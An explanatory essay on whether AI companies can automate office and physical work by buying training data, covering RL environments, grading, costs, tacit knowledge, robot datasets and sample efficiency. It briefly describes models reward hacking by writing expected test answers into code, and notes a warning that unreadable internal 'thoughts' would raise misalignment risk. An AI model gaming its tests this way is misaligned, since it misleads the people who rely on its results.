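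Mechanize's founders rely on the same training methods but expected in 2025 that automation would take much longer. Erdil told Patel in a separate interview that around 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu put the date about five years earlier. They think outsiders underestimate how much a job involves. Most of a travel agent's work, for example, is not booking hotels and flights.

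They are also cautious about the fifth premise. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) compare AI to compilers, the programs that translate readable code into machine instructions. Compilers produce nearly all machine code, yet software engineers still have jobs. The founders expect AI to push engineers towards planning, testing and coordination at first. They think software engineering could be one of the last office jobs to disappear completely, though it was one of the first AI began to automate.

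### Demonstrations first, then practice

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu expect developers to train a model on demonstrations by professionals before using RL. The order matters because RL needs some successful attempts to learn from. If processing an invoice takes 20 steps and one wrong step spoils the result, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete about one invoice in a million. If demonstrations raise its accuracy to 90% per step, it will complete about 12% of them, which is enough for RL to work.

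RL lets developers improve a model by spending more on computing power instead of paying experts for demonstrations. Douglas said a company can pay people to break a task into parts and give feedback on each, or it can pay for more computing power and let the model try until it succeeds.

A good environment takes a lot of work to build. It needs copies of software, graded tasks, and the files and messages of a realistic company, according to Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes copies of Slack, Gmail and Salesforce that developers can combine, so that a simulated colleague might message the model halfway through a task to change what it should build. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that Besiroglu compared the process to making "a very boring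 video game".

In May 2025 the founders thought the existing training environments were far too simple. Many had no internet access, most allowed no more than two collaborators, and a standard tool for using Slack couldn't search messages. Models trained in them became good at the tasks they practised but did poorly on others. The founders called this essentially a data problem and expected richer environments to produce models that could learn on the job, as people do. There is a separate dispute about whether models can learn what their training data lacks.

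Proponents cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a precedent. Before it, developers usually had to train a model separately for each language task, but GPT-3 could handle many tasks after seeing a few examples. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect reinforcement learning (RL) across thousands of varied environments to have a similar effect on office skills. The forum post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* mocks the related promise that progress will jump once AI companies get good environments.

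### Why code is easier to grade than a client's request

A programming task can come with tests, which run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. For example, a function that should add 20% tax passes if it returns 1,200 when given 1,000. The tests take almost no effort to run and give the same result for the same code, so a model can practise thousands of times without a person checking its work. A model can still cheat, for instance by finding the expected answers and writing them directly into the code, which is a form of reward hacking. But tests are a much more reliable signal than a person's opinion of an essay.

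Suppose a client asks a software firm to make invoices easier to approve, but hasn't decided what "easier" means and may only work it out by rejecting the first two versions. Tests can confirm that the approval button works, but not that the firm understood the request or that another engineer will be able to maintain the code in three years. Erdil and colleagues say that until developers can grade these parts of the work, nobody can know whether an AI can act as an independent engineer. Similarly, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) note in *Sweatshop data is over* that a simple scoring script can't measure whether an AI would make an effective lawyer, because that depends on how good its arguments are and whether it wins in court.

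One partial solution is for an expert to write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, which a person or another model then uses to score the answer. Another is what Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write a new program that behaves identically, and the grader compares the two. This could turn existing software into a large supply of long tasks that a computer can grade. The three admit that engineers seldom copy programs exactly, and they doubt that this method alone would lead to the automation of all labour.

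Douglas pointed out that some long tasks are easier to judge than short ones. It is fairly clear whether a website stays up and people like it, even when nobody could score a single line of its code. But such results arrive slowly. If an accounting error only shows up at the next audit, a model can't practise the task thousands of times a day. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who doubted that Mechanize's approach would work for nontechnical jobs because success in them is harder to measure.

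### Paying once for a skill

Training a model on one kind of work can cost millions of dollars and still be cheap. Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, uses the example of tax returns. People and businesses pay for the work again with every return, while teaching a model to file returns is a cost that a company pays once. For invoices, the average cost is

$$\text{cost per invoice} = \frac{F}{N} + c$$

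where $F$ is the cost of training the skill, $N$ is the number of invoices the model processes and $c$ is the cost of running the model on one invoice.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, give figures that help to estimate $F$. They assume that each attempt at a task will soon use 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which costs $7.50. At 64 attempts per training run, a task costs $480 per run and $2,400 over five runs. They argue that a company spending this much on computing power should also spend thousands of dollars designing the task, because a poor task wastes the computing power.

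Suppose that training a model to process invoices takes 2,000 such tasks. The computing power costs $4.8 million, and building the tasks costs another $4.8 million. Expert demonstrations add $400,000 (4,000 hours at $100 an hour), which brings the total to $10 million. Suppose also that running the model costs 50 cents per invoice, while a clerk paid $30 an hour takes six minutes per invoice, which costs $3.

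| Invoices processed | Training cost per invoice | Total cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10.00 | $10.50 |
| 4 million | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| 100 million | $0.10 | $0.60 |

The model costs the same as the clerk at 4 million invoices. If a clerk must spend two minutes checking each one, the break-even point rises to about 6.7 million. But if only one company uses the procedure, on 20,000 invoices a year, recovering the $10 million would take 200 years. The argument is therefore strongest for skills that many employers need in the same form, unless models can learn a company's own procedures from a few examples.

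The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) puts annual wages at about $18 trillion in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Douglas said the cost of collecting the data is trivial compared with the salaries of office workers.

willdepue estimates that AI companies already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, not counting what they spend on their own collection, and forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. That would take a 14-fold rise, or nearly a doubling every year from 2026, unless the companies' internal spending makes up some of the difference. The forecast assumes that they will come to treat data as equal in importance to computing power and budget accordingly. Even $100 billion would be only about 0.6% of US wages.

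A large market for expert data already exists. According to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), typical trainers earn between $20 and $200 an hour to write tasks and grade answers. Mercor, the company Foody runs, says it pays out more than $2 million a day. That is over $700 million a year, about a tenth of willdepue's estimate for all suppliers.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

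AI companies got most of their early training data from the internet for free, but willdepue estimates that the internet holds only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and expects them to run out soon. It is less obvious what data the companies should buy next. They could add quantity with a million more clean invoices, quality with a more realistic copy of the ledger and a grader that is hard to fool, or coverage with handwritten delivery notes, foreign tax rules and duplicate bills from suppliers.

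willdepue calls coverage the binding constraint and claims that models would "surely" be as good at accounting as at software engineering if they had the same coverage of it. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil illustrate the point with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind. It used more computing power in training than GPT-3 did, but it could only play Go, because Go was all its training contained.

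The founders put different weight on quantity and quality in different essays. In June 2025 they stressed quantity. They calculated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had trained on maths problems that would take a person about six years to work through without a break. Using as much computing power for RL as companies then used for pretraining would require tasks worth about 10,000 years. If each task took a person eight hours, that would be about 11 million tasks, which would cost around $26 billion to build at $2,400 each. On those figures, a market of $100 billion a year is conceivable.

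By August, Mechanize was predicting that AI companies would favour fewer, better tasks. It argued that low-paid contractors had produced good enough data for early chatbots, but that training AI for long, difficult work requires full-time specialists who spend months building tasks. In *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (TIME, 2025), Perrigo disputed that low-paid data work was disappearing. Mechanize had a commercial reason to prefer expensive tasks, but Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) also prioritises the realism of environments over their number.

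### Chess engines and the last 1% of a job

willdepue's comparison of the economy to chess shows that a narrow machine can outperform people at something that seemed to need broad understanding. It is much weaker evidence that data can automate office work, because chess has fixed rules and a program can play itself millions of times. AlphaZero, a later program from the same developer as AlphaGo Zero, mastered chess without studying any human games. Douglas noted that one side always wins such games, so every game teaches the program something, whereas a model can fail at an office task every time.

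Besiroglu took the same history as a warning that long, independent work might require new ways of training models. Around 2020, he said, somebody could have wrongly called AlphaZero a small general intelligence that only needed text and context. Developers had to rethink how they trained models before they got useful language skills.

Unlike a game with fixed rules, a job also contains rare cases. willdepue argues that data covering these cases can be worth far more than their share of the work would suggest, because it can turn a system that handles 99% of a job into one that handles all of it. Economists call this O-ring logic, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

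The value of automating the last 1% of the work depends on how an employer can organise what remains. Imagine a company with 50 branches and one invoice clerk in each. A model that handles 99% of the invoices leaves half a clerk's work in total. If the branches can send their difficult invoices to one office, the company needs one clerk, and automating the last 1% saves one more salary. If each branch needs somebody on site for the rare cases, the company still needs 50 clerks, and automating the last 1% saves 50 salaries. willdepue's argument is much stronger in the second case. Even a system that handles every invoice may not do the clerk's whole job.

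### Recording people at work

The most direct way to collect demonstrations is to record people already doing the work. Douglas suggested that if developers could pretrain a model on "every screen in America", they could give it very different RL tasks than they can give a model trained only on the internet. In April 2026 Meta tried a version of this with its US employees, using software that captured clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use computers, such as choosing from dropdown menus. In a separate memo, its chief technology officer described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while staff direct and review them.

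Employees couldn't opt out at first. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the programme. They worried it would record passwords and immigration documents, and some feared it would help build their replacements. Meta had also announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce. In June the company let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes, then suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta said taking part would be optional if it returned.

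The episode shows that a company can collect such data easily but may struggle to keep its employees' consent. It doesn't show whether the recordings can teach a model to do office work, because Meta hasn't explained how it used them, and reports conflict on whether any model was trained on them. A recording of clicks also omits the reasons for them, and much work leaves no written record.

willdepue's own ideas for filling the gaps include persuading companies to stop deleting old files, buying companies for their data, and even running some at a loss to collect it. A reader replied that companies whose private knowledge becomes more valuable have less reason to share it with an AI company.

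### Evidence from coding and other work

The best evidence for the argument is how fast AI has learned to program. In May 2025 Douglas predicted that within about a year, agents would be able to do nearly a day of a junior engineer's work. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take people about 12 hours, so he was roughly right about tasks that a program can grade. Programming is also the field where the argument predicts the fastest progress, since the internet holds a lot of code and tests can grade it automatically.

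Several of these causes operate together, so it is hard to tell how much data contributed. Programming has plentiful examples, its results are easy to grade, and the people who build AI are experts in it. If easy grading matters most, buying the same amount of data about accounting might bring much smaller gains. willdepue attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity largely to focused data collection, but gives no comparison that separates its effect from those of better algorithms or more computing power. The evidence would be stronger if developers paid for the missing data in a field with little public data and no automatic grader, and models then became as good at it as they are at programming.

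Models have also improved at work other than coding. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) uses thousands of evaluations by workers to measure how well models do text-based tasks from the labour market. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks between 88% and 97% of the time by 2030. This supports the idea that models can improve at all kinds of office work. But success here means only that the work is of minimally sufficient quality, and the remaining failures may include the rare cases that determine whether a company still needs a person.

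Foody describes a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes by an AI agent. At first all of them found some easily, but six months later only 20 could. When the project added more tools and tasks that would take a person over ten hours, all 100 could find mistakes again. The agent had clearly improved at the original work, though Foody doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the project's data. The setback on longer tasks fits both willdepue's view that demand for data will keep growing and the sceptics' view that competence doesn't carry over easily to new conditions.

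Several of the people making the argument would profit if AI companies believed it. Mechanize sells environments, and Foody's company, Mercor, sells expert data. Douglas and Patel have both invested in Mechanize, and Patel disclosed his investment when he interviewed its founders. Scale AI, another data seller, sponsored both of Patel's interviews. Foody predicts that AI will keep needing people to teach it and that this will become a new class of work, the outcome that would also suit Mercor best. The economist Daron Acemoglu replied on the US television programme *60 Minutes* that the number of people in such jobs is small compared with the number AI will replace.

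## Work that leaves no written record

The argument from data assumes that work can take the form of tokens and that AI companies can obtain them. Computer code meets both conditions unusually well. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) explains why by distinguishing text that describes a task from text that is the task. A program is text, so a model that gets very good at predicting the next token of programs has learned to write them. A biography of a US president is also text, but a model that could predict every word of it would still not have learned how to win an election.

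Reed compares this to training the chess program AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also says Claude writes compellingly about Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online, but isn't great at playing it. That is one person's impression from spring 2026, so it is weak evidence about newer models.

Programmers store and share code on the website GitHub, but there is "no Github for closing a Series B", a start-up's second large round of investment. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching AI to code as well as it does would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work are now where coding would have been without the internet. At $50 an hour, 20 billion hours would cost $1 trillion, ten times what willdepue forecasts will be spent on data in 2030.

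Most jobs combine work done in text with work that happens outside it. With a contract or a ledger entry, the text is the work itself, while understanding what a client wants from a program mostly happens outside the code. The parts with no usable record lack one for different reasons. In a funding round, for example, the founder may sense that an investor is losing interest and change the subject, without being able to say what gave it away. The emails and draft terms exist, but the companies keep them private. And nobody knows whether the investor will accept a given price until the founder asks.

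### Skills that people can't put into words

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". This is called tacit knowledge. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, by the economist David Autor (2014), used the idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over. A programmer had to understand every step of a task before writing instructions for it. That worked for payroll, but nobody could write down the rules for breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph.

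Autor described two ways around the problem. The first is to simplify the surroundings until the machine no longer needs the skill. Robots install windshields on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but in 2014 people still replaced broken windshields because each repair was different. The second is machine learning, in which a program learns a pattern from examples. Nobody has to define a chair if the program can be trained on thousands of labelled pictures. Autor found the results inconsistent at the time, and computer scientists disagreed about whether the method would ever handle the important exceptions.

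Models have learned to write persuasive paragraphs from examples, so a skill doesn't have to be put into words before a machine can learn it. But the examples have to contain whatever the skilled person was responding to. A clerk might open an invoice, pause and phone the supplier because the wording of the covering email seems wrong. A screen recording captures the email, the pause and the call. With enough such recordings, and a note of which invoices turned out to be fraudulent, a model could learn which emails deserve a call. But if the clerk was suspicious because of a remark overheard in the corridor, the recording wouldn't include it, and more screen recordings wouldn't help.

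*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that microphones and cameras would capture some of what screen recordings miss. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras, four months would yield about 300 years of experience per job. That is quick, but covering 500 occupations would take half a million volunteers, and Meta struggled to keep the consent of its own staff. An event that a worker encounters once in ten years would also appear only about 30 times in the recordings for each job. Forethought accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who has them.

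### Knowledge that firms keep to themselves

A furniture company may know which suppliers pad their bills, which customers pay late but always pay, and how large a discount each one will settle for. Much of this is already in its ledgers and emails, so it is easy to turn into tokens. But the company makes money from knowing things its competitors don't. If an AI company trained a general model on these records, a competitor might benefit from them for the price of a subscription. Forethought reports that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. A reader of willdepue's essay expected most large firms to insist that AI companies keep none of their data, and claimed that many publishers who sold training rights to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it.

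Forethought first replies that firms will sell if the price is high enough. Suppose the furniture company's records are worth $5 million a year to it, while a model trained on them would save 200 similar companies $200,000 each. The total saving is $40 million a year, so an AI company that earned half of that could pay the furniture company twice what the records are worth to it and still make a profit. Some owners would refuse anyway, because they like running their business or hope for a better offer later.

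Forethought finds exclusive deals more convincing, in which the AI company trains a version of the model that only the furniture company may use. The furniture company keeps its advantage, but the AI company cannot spread the cost of training that version over many customers. Exclusive deals therefore make sense only if the model needs little extra training to learn how each company works.

Even then, firms may not trust the AI company to honour the agreement, employees may resist training their replacement, and the law may restrict the use of customers' data. Forethought expects competition to overcome most of this, since companies that hold out will struggle once a rival has automated. It guesses that AI will learn most work in competitive industries within a year, counted from when AI has taken over AI research and made it much faster, so the guess doesn't apply to today's models. Courts,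 public hospitals and tax offices also face much less competitive pressure.

Reed concludes instead that organisations with rare data have far more bargaining power than they realise. He also points out that AI companies could create the records themselves. They could build factories, hire people to wear cameras and motion sensors while they work, and take over one industry after another. They already use their own models for coding and for some marketing and legal work, which gives them data without asking anyone. To do the same in logistics or dentistry, they would have to run logistics firms and dental practices, which would take a lot of money and probably years.

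### Facts that exist only once people act

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among millions of people. He called this "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics can't convey this knowledge, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters. Prices convey this knowledge better. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it.

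The same problem affects training data. A dataset collected in the spring can't show which ship will have room in the autumn. But an AI agent in the shipper's office could look it up, just as the shipper does. Copies of one model could work in a million offices, each using local information. That would be closer to the decentralised economy Hayek favoured than to the planning board he opposed. His essay is therefore a weak argument against deployed AI agents, though a good one against relying on training data alone.

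Reed uses Hayek's idea to make a stronger claim, though he says he isn't sure he fully understands it. Nobody knows some facts yet, because people create them by choosing. Suppose a company sells invoice-checking software for $20 a month, and 40 of every 100 shops it approaches sign up, bringing in $800 a month. At $30, the company would earn more only if at least 27 signed up. Nobody knows whether that many would, including the shop owners, who have never had to decide.

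The company could ask a model to play the part of 10,000 shop owners, but their answers would depend on what the model already assumes about shops. A real trial with 100 shops might be too small to measure the sign-up rate precisely. If 30 signed up, the true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 39%. With 1,000 shops, the same result would narrow the range to between 27% and 33%. AI agents could contact all 1,000 in a day, so they might get this result much sooner than human salespeople. But finding out how many shops renew after a year takes a year, however much computing power the company has.

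Reed doubts that simulation can fill such gaps. He cites SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, where the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. If graders can be that wrong about code, a simulated electorate is unlikely to be a reliable guide to winning elections. Reed compares an AI that improves itself in isolation to the way he prepares for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning a strategy that becomes useless within minutes of starting the game.

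Simulation works well where the rules are known, as in chess, and fairly well where people understand the physics. Another of willdepue's readers said it doesn't work well for living cells, because people don't yet understand them well enough to model them.

Human workers face the same difficulty, though. A founder doesn't know what buyers will pay either, and finds out by trying a price and changing it. AI agents that can send offers and read the replies can do this too, and their work leaves records for later training. Reed accepts this. He argues against the idea that an AI will become superhuman at everything inside a data centre, and expects progress to come from putting models to work across the economy. How long that takes depends on the field. A price test may take weeks, while a new design for a military drone has to crash a few times before anyone knows how to improve it. The work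 itself may also change. If suppliers and buyers both leave negotiations to AI agents, records of how people negotiated will become less useful.

### Why a better algorithm can't replace missing data

Learning from less data helps a model only when some of that data is relevant to the task, so the common reply that future models will need much less data doesn't cover cases where no relevant data exists. Suppose a company has an unwritten agreement to pay one supplier in full even when a delivery is a few chairs short, because the supplier sends the rest the following week. If half of the other suppliers have similar agreements, and nothing in a model's data bears on this one, the model can only guess whether to approve an invoice for a short delivery. It will be wrong half the time, even if it learns a thousand times faster.

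Information theory states this as a general rule, the data processing inequality:

$$I(X; f(D)) \le I(X; D)$$

Here $X$ is the fact the model needs, $D$ is the data, and $f$ is any processing of the data. $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No processing can extract more information about $X$ than the data contains, so if the data contains none, the result contains none either. willdepue, who is far more optimistic than Reed about automation, agrees that no amount of data efficiency can replace data that doesn't exist.

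Reed goes too far when he suggests that most interesting tasks have no relevant data. The internet has plenty of text about how people bargain, and a model can learn something from it about the next negotiation. More accurately, most jobs require many skills for which there is some data and a few facts for which there is none. A phone call to the purchasing manager would supply the missing fact about the chairs, so a model that can recognize when it needs such a fact and request it may not need it in training. How well a model can learn the skills depends largely on how much it can learn from a few examples.

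### Physical and caring work

Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. The other 63% involve at least some physical or in-person work. Even if AI learned everything people do at a computer, most jobs would still need a robot or a person for part of the work.

Robots had no equivalent of the internet to learn from. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) explains that the usual method, steering a robot by remote control, is expensive and slow, and tends to cover only a narrow range of places and tasks. Companies have found a cheaper method, in which people carry a handheld device that records how they grasp and move things, without a robot present. Xiaomi's researchers used more than 100,000 hours of these recordings. The start-up Generalist AI gathered 270,000 hours from homes, warehouses and other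 workplaces for its model GEN-0, and announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". It used half a million hours for the next version, according to *GEN-1*. *RoboJEPA* (2026) mentions a model called Dyna-2 that was trained on a still larger collection, which includes video of people as well as robots.

| Model | Hours of training data | Equivalent in full-time working years |
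|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | Over 50 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 135 |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 250 |
| Dyna-2 | Over 1 million | Over 500 |

These numbers are growing quickly, but 250 working years is less than Forethought proposes to record for a single job. Generalist AI's announcement about data was therefore premature, and the company later nearly doubled its dataset.

Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported in April that, by the company's own figures, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the previous version, and needed only about an hour of robot data to learn a new one. Humanoid Guide's catalogue entry *GEN-1.5* describes a later version that learns new tasks from demonstrations lasting 3 to 12 seconds. If that holds up in real use, a shortage of robot data will matter much less for simple tasks.

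Generalist AI also acknowledged that GEN-1 "does not solve all tasks" and, according to The Robot Report, that some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful. A robot that does 50 household tasks a day at 99% has a 61% chance of getting through the day without a mistake. Dropping a sock doesn't matter, but a robot that helps a frail person out of bed three times a day and fails 1% of the time will fail about once a month.

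Variety and precision also need different data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that a robot may cope well with unfamiliar rooms and objects while its fine movements remain limited by the handling examples it learned from. Simulation can supply some of these examples. NVIDIA describes the training data for its robot model GR00T N1 as a pyramid, with web data and videos of people at the base, synthetic data in the middle, and a small amount of data from real robots at the top. But a simulator can reproduce a falling box far more accurately than a frightened patient. Recording real care is also difficult because it means filming people when they are ill or undressed.

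CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reports that Tau Robotics is offering some San Francisco residents a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. The robots vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash. Each costs $50,000 to make, so earning that back would take almost 1,700 paid hours, even if repairs and supervision were free. Experts told CBS that wider adoption would take years, while The Economist, in *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026), expects it to come faster than most people assume.

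Employers can also change the workplace to suit the robot, as Autor described. In 2014 he wrote that no robot could replace the people who picked goods from warehouse shelves, although Amazon already had robots that carried the shelves to them. According to The Week's *The robot revolution*, *The New York Times* reported from internal documents that Amazon expects robots to replace about 600,000 jobs, although its sales should double by 2033. Some of these may be jobs it would otherwise have created. A warehouse is also far easier to redesign than a patient's bedroom.

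The number of robots is another limit, because a company can copy a software agent in minutes but manufacturers must build each robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped about 16,500 humanoids between July and September 2026, nearly four and a half times as many as in the same months of 2025. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports a similar count from another research firm, which found that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Manufacturers would need ten years to increase output a thousandfold if it doubled annually, or just under five at the past year's growth rate. willdepue's estimate that physical work runs about three years behind office work may be right about what robots can do, but three years looks too short to build enough of them.

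### Work valued because a person does it

People might keep some work even if machines had every skill. A correctly checked invoice is worth the same whoever checked it, but a court considering an accident wants testimony from someone who saw it. Lawyers can cross-examine that person, and the state can punish a witness who lies. A model might write a clearer account, but more training data can't make it a witness. However, a camera that filmed the accident could make the witness unnecessary.

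A model might reason about the law as well as a judge does, but it lacks a judge's authority. People who lose a case accept the ruling partly because it comes from someone who holds public office and answers for the decision. Legislators could give a model that authority, probably for parking fines long before murder trials. Until they do, a judge has to sign any ruling a model drafts, so courts may need fewer clerks but about as many judges.

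A friend who visits someone in hospital gives up an evening to be there. A chatbot can talk to a million people at once without anyone making that sacrifice, though a lonely patient may still prefer it to an empty room. Therapists, teachers and carers provide something like friendship as part of their jobs. Some of their clients will insist on a person, and others will accept a machine if it is much cheaper or available at three in the morning.

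Chess, which willdepue cites as a game that machines mastered without general intelligence, also shows this preference. Engines have been stronger than the best players for decades, yet people still follow matches between human champions. Few players earn a living from chess, however, so a lasting taste for human performance doesn't guarantee many jobs. The preference probably protects far more people in nursing and teaching, but those jobs also include a lot of paperwork, and few patients or pupils care who does that.

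## Whether models can learn what their training data lacks

No dataset will cover every skill a job requires, so the argument from data also depends on how well models pick up new skills from a few examples, which is called sample efficiency. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a model is deployed. A new clerk usually has both abilities. After three deliveries from the same supplier arrive with chairs missing, the clerk knows that the missing chairs always come the following week, and still knows it a year later.

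Patel, whose podcast aired much of the case for data, thinks models are weak at both. He argued in June 2025 that they don't learn on the job, and in June 2026 that they need up to a million times as much data as a person does.

### Learning on the job

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models to produce his podcast. He rated them "5/10" at jobs that ought to suit them, such as tidying up a transcript or choosing clips to post. His main complaint was that they never got better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things over many months, such as what his audience liked, and he had no way to give a model that experience.

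A user can write better instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one notes on what went wrong, so no student learns to play, however good the notes become.

Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Some tools summarise a long session so that the model can continue, but the summary can leave out something important. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid an optimisation it had worked out with Patel because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

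He therefore rejected Bricken's claim that existing methods and more data could automate office work. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does.

In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, agreed with much of it but not with the idea that models learn in a fundamentally different way from people. He suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to RL. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each correction, but he considered these to be shrinking differences of degree. He also doubted that poor learning on the job was usually the main obstacle. At programming, the models of 2025 couldn't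 match a person who had only three hours, which he blamed on confusion and poor skills as agents. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought some extra training on examples and a little RL would probably be enough.

Even if models differ from clerks only in how many examples they need, that difference can decide whether a company needs a clerk. If a clerk needs three corrected invoices and a model needs 3,000, a supplier that sends ten invoices a year would take 300 years to send that many. But if the model needs only 30, three years of old records might be enough.

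A co-author of *AI 2027* also replied, giving a 50% chance that models would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He expected crude versions first, in which companies would retrain a model on records of its recent work every week, and later every day.

By 2026 developers had several ways to help models retain what they learn from experience. The simplest is to let the model keep notes. OpenAI's memory features helped GPT-6 Astra achieve its near-perfect score on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, so notes can make a large difference. But those games are short, while Patel's standard is what an editor has learned after six months. Some of that knowledge may be as hard to write down as how to play the saxophone.

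A second approach changes the model's weights. In on-policy self-distillation, a technique Forethought considers promising, the model attempts a task while a copy of it has access to a worked example or a correction. Training then moves the model towards what the copy would have done, so it needs the example less next time. This could turn a manager's comment into a lasting skill, but it could also damage older skills. A company that wanted to keep its procedures private would need its own version of the weights.

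The third approach is to improve how models learn within a session. Forethought reports that this kind of learning is much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, though it still has large weaknesses. It expects the best results if models can store internal "thoughts" instead of words, which might capture skills that notes can't. Greenblatt warned that storing thoughts this way would greatly increase the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. People can't read a model's internal states nearly as well as its notes.

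### Up to a million times more data

Patel's second argument, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, compares how much language people and models learn from. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

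The senses take in much more than language. Patel puts the total, including sight and sound, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The size of the gap depends on which total one uses:

| What the person has taken in | Compared with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Compared with a model trained on 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens of language | 50,000 times less | 1 million times less |
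| 100 billion tokens from all the senses | 100 times less | 2,000 times less |

A million is therefore the top of the range. The comparison also ignores how much the model has learned. An 18-year-old doesn't know the tax law of thirty countries or a dozen programming languages. If a model had learned as much as 1,000 people with completely different educations, the ratio for each person's worth of knowledge would fall from 50,000 to 50.

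Single skills make a fairer comparison, and Patel gives two good examples. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's 16 years of childhood count as preparation. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work.

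A common reply is that evolution gave people the equivalent of pretraining, so a baby doesn't start from nothing. Patel answers that the genome is too small to store what a trained model stores. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, since its three billion letters at two bits each fit in 0.75 gigabytes. He thinks evolution instead found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens during a person's life. If so, evolution helps explain why people learn more efficiently than models, but the difference remains. It would also mean that instructions for building a far more efficient learner can fit in less than a gigabyte, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build one.

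Patel adds that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each further skill. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. But he says that a model, even after pretraining, learns each office skill from hundreds of experts, who write examples and scoring guides for work as narrow as polishing Word documents. This is good evidence that models learn inefficiently, but it doesn't show how much data they need. AI companies may buy more than they need because a slightly better model earns far more than the extra data costs.

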